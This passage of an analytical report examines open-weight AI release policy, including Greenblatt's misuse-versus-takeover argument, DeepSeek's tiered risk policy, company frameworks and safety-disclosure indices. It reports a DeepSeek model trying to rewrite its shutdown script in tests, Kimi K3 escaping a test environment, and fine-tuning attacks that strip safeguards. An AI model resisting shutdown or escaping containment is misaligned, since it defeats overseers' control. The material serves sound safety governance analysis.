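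Independence matters to governments and businesses that don't want a foreign company to cut off their access. In China, independence is also national policy. Shen (2026) reports researchers' view that open-weight models have been crucial to the country's technological competition with the United States, and that Beijing is weighing this against the security risks. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy quoted by Shen, thinks China may eventually decide that some models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

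These benefits are a stronger argument for having open-weight models in general than for any particular release. Last year's open-weight model may be good enough for a clinic that needs privacy or a ministry that fears losing access. To justify releasing a more dangerous model, the developer has to identify what people will gain from the improvement.

### Whether release could be worth the expected deaths

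Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks releasing weights may do more good than harm, while accepting that the harm could be very large. The earlier arguments were all that the harm would be small or at least avoidable. Greenblatt made his argument in 2025, after Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with basic technical training.

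Greenblatt estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that releasing open-weight models that have reached that level would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had such abilities. Most of these deaths come from an added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he puts at 30 million deaths. He thinks the models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase of about 0.3 points or some chance of much deadlier outbreaks.

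If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, so he thinks such releases would be harmful when judged on misuse alone.

His case for release rests on a different danger, that far more powerful AI systems could take control from humans. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies fine-tune models freely and study their inner workings, which could help make later systems safer. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

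The conclusion depends heavily on those estimates, as a rough calculation shows. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths from takeover. A year of open releases would need to reduce that number by only one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths from misuse. If the risk of takeover were a thousand times smaller, the reduction would have to be about 6%, which is much harder to believe.

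Such a small effect could also be in the opposite direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights may help outsiders build more powerful AI sooner, which he considers probably bad. If that raised the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000 more than the safety research lowered it, release would increase both dangers. Nobody can measure either effect nearly that precisely, so the argument depends on judgement about which is larger. The benefit would also shrink if closed developers gave safety researchers better access to their models.

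Greenblatt would not advocate for such releases, and he thinks a company that made one without an impartial third party's decision would be acting unilaterally and aggressively. His advice is mainly for people worried about AI takeover, who he thinks should not campaign against releases at this level. He still wants companies to test for weapons risk, filter out dangerous virology data and push for better screening of DNA orders. He guesses that filtering might halve the risk or cut it to a third. He expects open release to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

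### How DeepSeek's policy decides on a release

DeepSeek turned several of these arguments into a procedure in a policy published on 3 December 2026. The public document, a 12-page summary, covers both open weights and hosted services. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that releasing a model's weights and hosting it require separate approvals.

DeepSeek first tests the model in four risk domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The domains do not include radiological or nuclear weapons. In each domain, according to 程, the tests examine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough.

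DeepSeek tests its open-weight models without the safeguards that run on its servers. ChinaTechNews reports that in a recent evaluation by the consultancy Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloaded the weights would get the model without those guardrails.

DeepSeek then compares the results with two references, the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. It assigns one of three tiers in each domain:

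| Tier | Position of the new model | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, safeguard-free testing, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

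A red-line analysis assesses how close the remaining risk is to a level that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. For L2 models, the policy prioritises safeguards that still work after release, which favours changes to the weights over server-side filters.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, with a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. They come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that both L2 and L3 releases need the committee's approval. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek requires the teams evaluating safety to be independent of those managing releases. This independence is a useful protection, but employees of a company that wants to publish models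 still make the final decision.

DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists options that include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing dangerous capabilities.

### Placing a model in the tiers

Heron is an invented model with a single score out of 100 in each domain. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, so its real decisions would be less clear-cut than in this example.

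| Domain | Best open-weight model | Closed frontier | Heron | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 55 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 70 | 58 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 65 | 38 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 61 | L3 |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek classifies each domain separately, so Heron's L3 result for loss of control would block its release unless DeepSeek documented a safety margin. An overall ranking would make Heron look like an L2 model, because its average score of 53 is well below the closed average of about 69. Separate classification is sensible because a model needs only one dangerous ability to do serious harm.

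If DeepSeek finds enough of a margin and publishes Heron, the best open-weight score for chemical and biological risks rises from 50 to 58. A later model that scores 57 would then be L1 and could skip the red-line analysis, although it would have been L2 before Heron. The tiers therefore have the weakness shown in the compounding example. A competitor's reckless release would move the L1 boundary in the same way.

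The policy contains a partial remedy. 程 reports that DeepSeek will record the severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution for each kind of harm. The cumulative contribution could reveal a series of small increases that the tiers miss, if DeepSeek calculates it from a fixed starting point. DeepSeek would also need to act on the result.

The choice of test can also change a model's tier. On Moonshot's exploit test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which would put Kimi in L1 for cyberattacks. On AISI's simulated networks, Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which would put it in at least L2. A company that can choose its tests after seeing the results could often pick one that puts its model in the lower tier.

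### What DeepSeek will and won't publish

DeepSeek's future model cards should contain much more than its earlier ones. In each, the company will state that it evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk domains covered, summarize the results, including any external tests, and give its reasons for release. If DeepSeek follows through, readers will be able to find those reasons in the model card and compare them with the test results.

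ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models. The company documents the margin internally, so outsiders could learn that an L3 model passed without learning how narrowly. A summary of results also need not include the questions, the number of attempts or the reference models' scores, all of which readers would need to check a model's tier.

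DeepSeek's tests without safeguards may still underestimate what an attacker could do. 刘 and TechNode both describe removing protections at the service level, which are the filters on DeepSeek's servers. If DeepSeek removed only those, the model could still have refused dangerous requests because of its training. Neither article mentions malicious fine-tuning, so a model card that described how testers dealt with refusals would help clarify what the results show.

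The policy's legal protections are also weak. 程 reports that licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the identified harms, but DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence, which has no restrictions on misuse.

刘 writes that it is unclear how strictly companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first DeepSeek model to reach L2 or L3 will provide some evidence. If it is stronger than Kimi, DeepSeek will have to choose between a slow review and the attention that comes with releasing the best open-weight model.

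### How Meta, Google and OpenAI compare

Meta, Google and OpenAI set thresholds by describing dangerous abilities, whereas DeepSeek's tiers depend on the position of other models. The table compares the first three companies' early 2025 frameworks with DeepSeek's policy.

| Developer | What can block open weights | How other companies' models affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant uplift towards a catastrophic outcome | Meta considers only outcomes that existing tools can't already produce |
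| Google, February 2025 | No explicit ban, but dangerous models call for protection against theft of the weights | Google's adoption of its safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High capability without sufficient safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | A closed-frontier result in any domain without a documented margin | Other models determine the tier |

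Meta has the most direct rule. If a model reaches Meta's High risk level, only a small research team can use it until Meta has reduced the risk, and if a model reaches Critical, Meta stops developing it. Google's framework recommends increasingly strong security for the weights of models with dangerous abilities. Protecting weights from theft makes little sense if anyone can download them, so this recommendation is a reason not to publish them, even though the framework doesn't explicitly ban publication.

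OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Those conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. 刘 reports that the company described new risk-management measures in November 2026, so its rules may have changed.

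All three frameworks therefore allow some use of the marginal-risk argument, though none depends on it as heavily as DeepSeek's tiers. A fixed threshold would have blocked the ninth release in the example above unless the developer invoked an exception.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines exceptions of this kind. It warns that a company may wrongly conclude that it can lower its safeguards without adding risk, when total risk would stay the same only under certain conditions. Standards could also erode suddenly, if one company lowered its safeguards and many others followed at once, or gradually, through small increases in risk that go unnoticed. Companies could reverse this erosion for hosted models by restoring their filters. An open-weight release that sets off the same reaction permanently raises the baseline risk,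 because nobody can withdraw the model.

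## How many developers publish misuse evaluations?

Few of the best-known open-weight developers publish misuse evaluations of their main models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined the flagship models of nine AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose flagships are all hosted models, had published test results on hacking and on biological or chemical weapons. The index found no results on either subject for DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3, whose weights anyone can download, and a single hacking score for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5. It also found no results for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but usually not those of the "Max" versions.

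Because the index grades only flagship models, it misses some of the best disclosures about open weights. OpenAI's grade is for GPT-5.5, so it doesn't reflect the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Meta's grade also leaves out Code World Model, an open-weight model for programmers. Song and colleagues tested that model's knowledge of biology and chemistry and its ability to design experiments, and found that it did no better than gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder. Readers need this kind of comparison to judge marginal risk.

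### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It collected public documents up to 3 June 2026, sent each company a 35-question survey, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

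Misuse testing falls under the Risk Assessment domain. The overall score also reflects factors such as whistleblowing policies and military contracts, so a company can raise its score without testing its model.

| Company and model | Chemical and biological tests | Hacking tests | Outside testing before release | Risk Assessment grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | Detailed | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
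| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Detailed | Detailed | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | Detailed | Yes | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Detailed | Detailed | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score | None commissioned | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None found | None found | None found | F | 0.87 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Benchmark scores | Benchmark scores | Not specified | D- | 0.65 |
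| DeepSeek, V4 | None found | None found | None found | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | None found | None found | None found | F | 0.33 |

The four companies best known for open weights have an average overall score of 0.64, compared with 1.78 for the other five. But keeping weights private doesn't guarantee good disclosure, since xAI scored lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment.

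### Why GLM-5 got an F

The Risk Assessment domain has six indicators. The table shows the evidence the panel had for GLM-5 and, for comparison, some of the fullest disclosures by other companies.

| Indicator | Evidence for GLM-5 | What other companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Z.ai released the same version it had tested for safety, but gave no details of any weapons tests. It reported 43.2% on CyberGym. | Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards and described the tests behind that rating. |
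| Elicitation, meaning how testers brought out the model's full ability | Nothing | Anthropic tested versions without safety training and gave the model specialist biology tools. |
| Human uplift trials | Nothing | No company reported one for its current flagship. |
| Independent review of the company's own evaluations | Nothing | No company reported one. |
| Outside testing before release | Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none. | OpenAI gave some evaluators a version that refused less often. |
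| Bug bounties, meaning rewards for finding weaknesses | No public programme | OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all five of its biology questions. |

The grading scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." The evidence clearly supports "no credible assessment", but missing documents can't establish that serious harm was uncontrolled. GLM-5 might have been too weak to add much to what attackers could already do, or it might have been quite dangerous, and Z.ai's documents don't show which.

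The Future of Life Institute noted GLM-5's CyberGym score but treated it as unrelated to risk assessment, apparently because Z.ai presented it as an ordinary benchmark. The institute did count CyberGym among Anthropic's hacking evaluations. This distinction is reasonable for judging whether a company has a process for managing risk, but the score is equally informative about how well GLM-5 can hack, however Z.ai presents it. Z.ai reported 84.5% on the same benchmark for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so even a score published as advertising can reveal a rapid rise in hacking ability.

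Some indicators also suit hosted models better than open weights. A bounty for jailbreaks helps a company fix the filters on its server, but someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Elicitation is more relevant to open weights because it includes fine-tuning and testing without safeguards. Readers comparing open-weight models should therefore check the evidence for each indicator before the grade.

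### Why another index ranks open developers higher

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an audit by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Five open-weight developers outscored eight closed ones overall and in every domain. The audit covers 15 areas, including how companies acquire training data, who can use the model and what they monitor after release (Stanford University, 2025). Misuse testing is only a small part of the audit, so a company can score well by describing its data and computing power while reporting little about weapons.

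The two audits also cover different sets of companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the 13 models in the transparency index. The five with downloadable weights are IBM's Granite 3.3, AI21 Labs' Jamba-1.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4. The *AI Safety Index* does not include IBM or AI21. Mistral is in the transparency index, but with a closed model, Mistral Medium 3.

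*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score alone contributes 19 points to the average for a group of five. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* describes DeepSeek and Meta, two of the most prominent open developers, as quite opaque.

Publishing weights can also earn a developer marks automatically. Anyone who downloads a model can usually read its size and architecture from the files, even if the developer has written very little about it. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, which all entered closed models, scored nothing for basic information of this kind. An open model's files don't show whether its developer tested it for misuse.

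### What 500 model cards mention

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger sample in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They searched the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, as of 11 January 2026, for words related to the risks in a US government framework.

Almost all the models, 498, had a model card. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, and words about CBRN appeared in 256, or 51%. Fewer cards, 183, included words about harmful bias.

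These figures are weak evidence of testing. A card could count towards the 256 because it includes a ban on using the model to make weapons, or because it has a heading like the one in Llama 4's card, with no results underneath. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test. If the word search was thorough, at most about half the cards contained a CBRN evaluation, and the share is probably far lower.

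The survey also counts models rather than developers. Qwen models accounted for 96 of the cards, or 19.2% of the sample, and these cards tended to contain few safety words. If Alibaba added one sentence about weapons to every Qwen card, the CBRN count could rise by up to 96, even if no one ran a test.

Only 106 of the 500 models came with an acceptable use policy, which tells people what they may not do with a model. At least 61% used permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which leave little legal room for such restrictions. The researchers therefore doubt that a policy published alongside one of these licences would be enforceable. Even an enforceable ban on making weapons would not show whether the model could help someone make them.

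### Whether larger developers disclose more

A developer's size and popularity explain little of how much it writes about safety. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety words in its card, with downloads accounting for less than 1% of the variation. The developer's identity mattered more. Meta and Google used many more safety words than Alibaba did for Qwen.

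Alibaba is enormous and Mistral is fairly small, but both got an F for Risk Assessment in the *AI Safety Index*. The much smaller Apertus team tested its models without refusals and published the results. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, ranked in the middle. The index suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

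Cost may explain why a developer skips some misuse tests, but it is a poor explanation for publishing no results at all. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), several people interviewed around the World AI Conference in Shanghai argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less for testing. That may be why a company doesn't repeat OpenAI's fine-tuning study or recruit hundreds of people for an uplift trial. But running a public question set such as WMDP costs very little compared with training a leading model.

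Regulation may matter more. The same report found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that the authorities focus on information security and political content. A company can therefore put much effort into safety without publishing a report about pathogens or exploits. Chinese regulation doesn't explain the case of Mistral, which is a French company.

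### What has changed since 2025

The overall grades are a poor guide to trends. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F between December 2025 and July 2026, and Z.ai from a D to a D-, but the index had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. It is safer to compare the evidence for one indicator, dangerous capability evaluations. The table covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and combines the Future of Life Institute's evidence from summer 2025, its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) from the following winter, and the 2026 index.

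| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1: nothing | R1: nothing | V4: nothing |
| Z.ai | GLM-4: nothing | GLM-4.6: tested, no details | GLM-5: tested, no details, one hacking score |
| Alibaba | Not covered | Qwen3-Max: nothing | Qwen 3.5 Max: nothing |
| Meta | Llama 4: brief description, no figures | Llama 4: brief description, no figures | Muse Spark: detailed results |
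| xAI | Grok 3: nothing | Grok 4: benchmark scores | Grok 4.1: benchmark scores |

Meta's reporting improved the most, but its flagship also changed from the open-weight Llama 4 to the hosted Muse Spark. Llama 4 came with about one page on the most serious risks, while Muse Spark has a long report. Meta has also published such results for Code World Model, which is downloadable, so the move to hosting doesn't fully explain the improvement.

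Uplift trials have become rarer for flagship models, and the lack of them affects closed models as well as open ones. In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial to test whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. It also ran uplift trials for Opus 4.6, but reported none for Opus 4.7.

Chinese developers have been slow to publish safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025, none of them Chinese. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or the French developer Mistral. DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December 2026. A policy is only a plan for testing, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened theirs by softening or dropping earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as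 capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as eroding the voluntary system before governments have a durable replacement.

### What the audits miss

A developer that published no evaluation may still have run one. Z.ai's answers suggest that it tested GLM-5 for safety but kept the results private. DeepSeek's September 2025 Nature paper included a long safety evaluation of R1, yet the winter index recorded nothing for R1. That omission is defensible for an indicator about capabilities, but someone reading only the index might conclude that DeepSeek had published no safety tests.

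Third parties have published some tests of Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT found most coding models had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT left most results anonymous, so downloaders can't tell which models did badly.

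Language adds to the problem. CAICT's 58-page report is in Chinese, and the newsletter ChinAI translates such documents for readers abroad. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its panel of seven experts a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of them leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. FLI used the same search procedure for every company, but it doesn't say in its account of that procedure which languages it searched in.

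Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. That was sensible, since a downloader is unlikely to find the policy either. Their figure therefore measures what reaches users, which can be less than what a company has written.

All these audits can reward publication more easily than quality. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. A developer that tests half-heartedly and publishes a reassuring score may therefore do better than one that tests thoroughly but doesn't publish the results. Chae and colleagues raise a related worry about "safetywashing", in which a company discloses plenty of figures that do little to make its models safer. The institute's panel can at least mark down weak methods, as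 it did with xAI, but a word count doesn't measure the quality of the methods.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and some indicators reflect this. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. Both indicators are in the Information Sharing domain, so they affect the overall scores but not the Risk Assessment grades.

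Only five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Z.ai was the only one of the four companies best known for open weights to do so. Reviewers called it more transparent than its Chinese peers, but its admission that it had commissioned no outside tests also counted against it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer and got the same F for Risk Assessment as Z.ai, which gives companies little reason to reply.

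New models also appear faster than auditors can assess them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 43 days after the *AI Safety Index* stopped collecting evidence. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that the model topped a coding leaderboard within a day. The institute behind the index chose companies partly from a leaderboard in April and did not include Moonshot or MiniMax, so the index has no grade for the developer of today's strongest open-weight model. It also predates Moonshot's exploit scores, Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's risk policy. Disclosure about hacking has probably improved since June. The institute publishes the index twice a year, so it can check in a later edition whether DeepSeek's model cards contain the test summaries promised in its policy.

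## Which disclosures are missing, and what would each one show?

Release documents contain little about how developers manage the risks specific to open weights. Casper and colleagues read the documents for the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. Six developers mentioned removing harmful material from the training data. Only OpenAI reported testing a version of its model that it had tampered with. None of the ten described training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing its copies.

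Casper and colleagues note that when a release doesn't mention a safeguard, the developer may have used it without writing about it, or no effective method may exist yet. A downloader can't tell which is true. Researchers and critics want ten kinds of information, from test scores to a contact for reporting problems.

### What the model can do without its safeguards

Developers should publish **capability results as well as refusal rates**. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) calls for developers to label the offensive hacking abilities and limits they find in pre-release testing. A complete disclosure would give a capability score for each kind of attack or weapon the developer names, next to the refusal rate on the same questions. Without the capability score, a model with no knowledge of nerve agents can look the same as one with extensive knowledge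 that refuses to answer.

The entry should also describe the kind of test. De Gregorio cites a DeepSeek-R1 score of over 90% on TACTL-183, a multiple-choice test of offensive hacking knowledge. A label reading "over 90% on offensive cyber tasks" would alarm most readers if it didn't mention that the questions were multiple-choice.

**Safeguard-free testing** matters because anyone with the weights can easily disable protections outside the model, as Casper and colleagues point out. A complete entry would state which protections were active in each test, including server filters and trained refusals. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a reassuring score applies to the downloadable model or only to the version on the company's website.

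Agarwal (2026) found that the set-up materially affected the results of an independent audit of Kimi K3. One set-up used Moonshot's own service, with step-by-step reasoning on and the provider's filter active. The other used the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. Agarwal concludes that single summary figures are too unstable for policy use. Because the reasoning setting and the filter changed together, the comparison can't show how much the filter contributed. A developer could show this by changing one setting at a time and publishing each result.

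Casper and colleagues also want **results after adversarial fine-tuning** and other kinds of tampering. A complete entry would describe the attacker the developer had in mind, the amount of training data and computing power used, the kinds of modification tried, and the scores before and after. These results would indicate how much tampering the safeguards withstand and how capable the model becomes once they are gone.

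Reports of how much training a defence withstands are hard to compare when some count examples and others count steps. Researchers often report that the defences they build withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while Casper and colleagues find that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. A step is one update to the weights, usually based on a batch of examples. If a batch has 16 examples, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so "withstood 4,800 examples" and "failed after 300 steps" could describe almost the same defence. Time and cost are easier to interpret. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

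### How hard the testers tried, and what they compared

Chae and colleagues want **methods described in enough detail to judge the testing**, including the evaluation procedure, the failures observed and the conditions under which safety got worse. For a misuse test, that means the model version, its tools, the number of questions and attempts, and the testers' expertise and available time.

A developer that writes only "testers found no dangerous answers" leaves out the number of requests tested, which readers need to judge how often the model might still help an attacker. If testers read 20 answers to typical dangerous requests and find none that would help, the true share of helpful answers could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If they read 200 and find none, the limit falls to about 1.5%.

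*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government institutes, is a useful example of how to disclose the limits of an evaluation. According to TechInformed, the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model, and their overall estimate was less certain because it relied on a single benchmark. A developer could include caveats like these in two sentences.

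Moonshot AI gives considerable detail about its ordinary benchmarks. Maier reports that in footnotes it names the software that ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, explains where competitors' scores came from, and discloses that it gave competing models zero for runs of a financial test in which they looked up reference answers online. The company could publish similar details about its exploit test without releasing the exploits. NVIDIA's model card for the earlier Kimi K3 lists the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data as "Undisclosed".

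Readers also need **the comparison models and thresholds**, as Transformer's criticism of shifting standards implies. A complete entry would state what result would have stopped the release and when the developer set that threshold. It would also give scores for the strongest downloadable model and a leading closed model, tested with the same tools and number of attempts. Without these, readers can't check claims that a model is "below our threshold" or "no worse than existing models."

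Özcan and colleagues write that in 2025 Anthropic thought its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high CBRN risk, while DeepSeek released the weights of an updated R1 that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. R1 may still have had less weapons knowledge. Anthropic had not disclosed its specific tests and thresholds, they write, so outsiders could not check whether R1 would have crossed those thresholds.

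A comparison with closed models should also state whether the closed models' safeguards were on. TechInformed reports that testers in the government study of Kimi K3 switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. Testing without those safeguards is suitable for comparing capabilities but not for estimating marginal risk.

### What the developer removed from the training data

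Model cards often omit **what filtering removed from the training data and whether the lost capability can be restored**. Casper and colleagues list the amount of data removed and the computing power spent on filtering as common omissions. These gaps make it hard to tell why filtering reduced dangerous knowledge in some studies but had little effect on gpt-oss. Filtering is more likely to have a lasting effect during pretraining, but some of the six developers that mentioned safety-related data work were describing later stages of training.

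The breadth of the filter also matters. Evidence collected by Casper and colleagues suggests that removing a whole field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than removing a narrow scientific topic. Removing examples of bad behaviour, such as toxic language, also seems to give little lasting protection. If a model card says only "we filtered harmful content", readers can't tell which of these was removed.

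A complete entry on data filtering would list the subjects, languages and training stages covered, and the share of documents removed. It would estimate, from a sample checked by hand, how much hazardous material the filter missed and how much harmless material it deleted. The second estimate matters because O'Brien and colleagues' efficient filter removed many harmless documents. The entry would also give the model's scores before and after filtering, and after attempts to restore the missing knowledge.

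Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores from before and after filtering. These scores are the hardest part for outsiders to reproduce because they don't have the unfiltered version. Maier suggests other developers could report the same comparison. But Maier found no general information about training data or computing power in the launch post, so readers can't relate the small drop in hacking ability to the amount of material removed.

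### Who checked the evidence and who approved the release

Özcan and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its safety framework or whether the framework works. **Outside evaluation** can help if the developer also publishes its terms, including who tested the model, which version they received, how long they had, who paid them, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing. The entry should report the testers' findings and any important advice the developer rejected.

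Without the terms of an evaluator's agreement with the developer, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator who reported no serious problems found none or wasn't allowed to discuss them. METR avoided this problem with gpt-oss by disclosing its nondisclosure agreement, but readers of the Apertus report have to guess what Spiez Laboratory found.

Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection for good-faith safety testing, and that some obstruct it with legal terms or technical barriers. A developer could add a sentence to the model card permitting independent researchers to test the model without an invitation and publish what they find.

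Özcan and colleagues think developers should release a model openly only when credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks. That requires **a release rationale and the name of whoever approved it**. Developers could organise the rationale as a safety case, which has a precise claim, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Özcan and colleagues credit this approach to the UK's AI Security Institute.

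Suppose a developer claims that its new weights will give attackers no significant new help with hacking. As evidence, it might report that, after malicious fine-tuning, the model scored well below an older downloadable model on three exploit tests. It would then argue that these tests cover the parts of an attack that people find hardest. Critics could dispute the scores, the choice of older model or the assumption about which parts are hardest. If the developer writes only that it "takes safety seriously", critics have much less to dispute.

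The entry should say who decided to release the model, whether that person or committee could have refused, and whether anyone objected. Otherwise readers can't judge whether the tests influenced the decision or the company had already announced a release date it was unlikely to change.

### What the developer expects to happen after release

Chae and colleagues point to risks in derivative models, including those whose origins are hard to see. A distilled model, for instance, may pick up the original's knowledge, style and refusal behaviour without containing any of its weights. If the model card doesn't mention the distillation, people who build on the new model can't tell where its behaviour came from.

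A complete entry for the original model would report whether its safety results still hold after compression, merging or harmless fine-tuning. An entry for a derivative would list the parent models, the changes made and the tests the new developer repeated. Without that information, someone who downloads a compressed copy can't judge whether the original model's card applies to it.

The final item is **a contact and a plan for problems found after release**. In a complete entry, the developer would give researchers a private way to report dangerous findings and state how soon it will reply. It would also name whom it would warn, such as hosting companies, software makers or health authorities. The developer should also specify when it would stop distributing the model, ask hosts to do the same, or publish a safer version and a corrected model card.

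Such a plan would have been useful in August 2026, when, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 attracted scrutiny for escaping a test environment. People who already had the weights would have known whether to expect a corrected model, a warning or no action.

### The proposed Safety Card

Chae and colleagues propose a standard form, the Safety Card, that covers many of these items. In their survey of 500 model cards, 376 had some safety-specific fields, but developers often buried the information in a general README file. Developers followed their own conventions, which made the cards hard to compare.

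The survey probably overestimates how often cards discuss weapons. It counted a card as mentioning CBRN if the card contained any word from a list that included forms of "capability" and "danger" as well as "nuclear" and "weapon", so a card that praised a model's "coding capabilities" would count. This strengthens the researchers' case for a standard form.

The Safety Card has nine sections:

| Section | What the developer reports |
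|---|---|
| 0. Scope and purpose | What the card covers, with a statement that it does not guarantee safe use |
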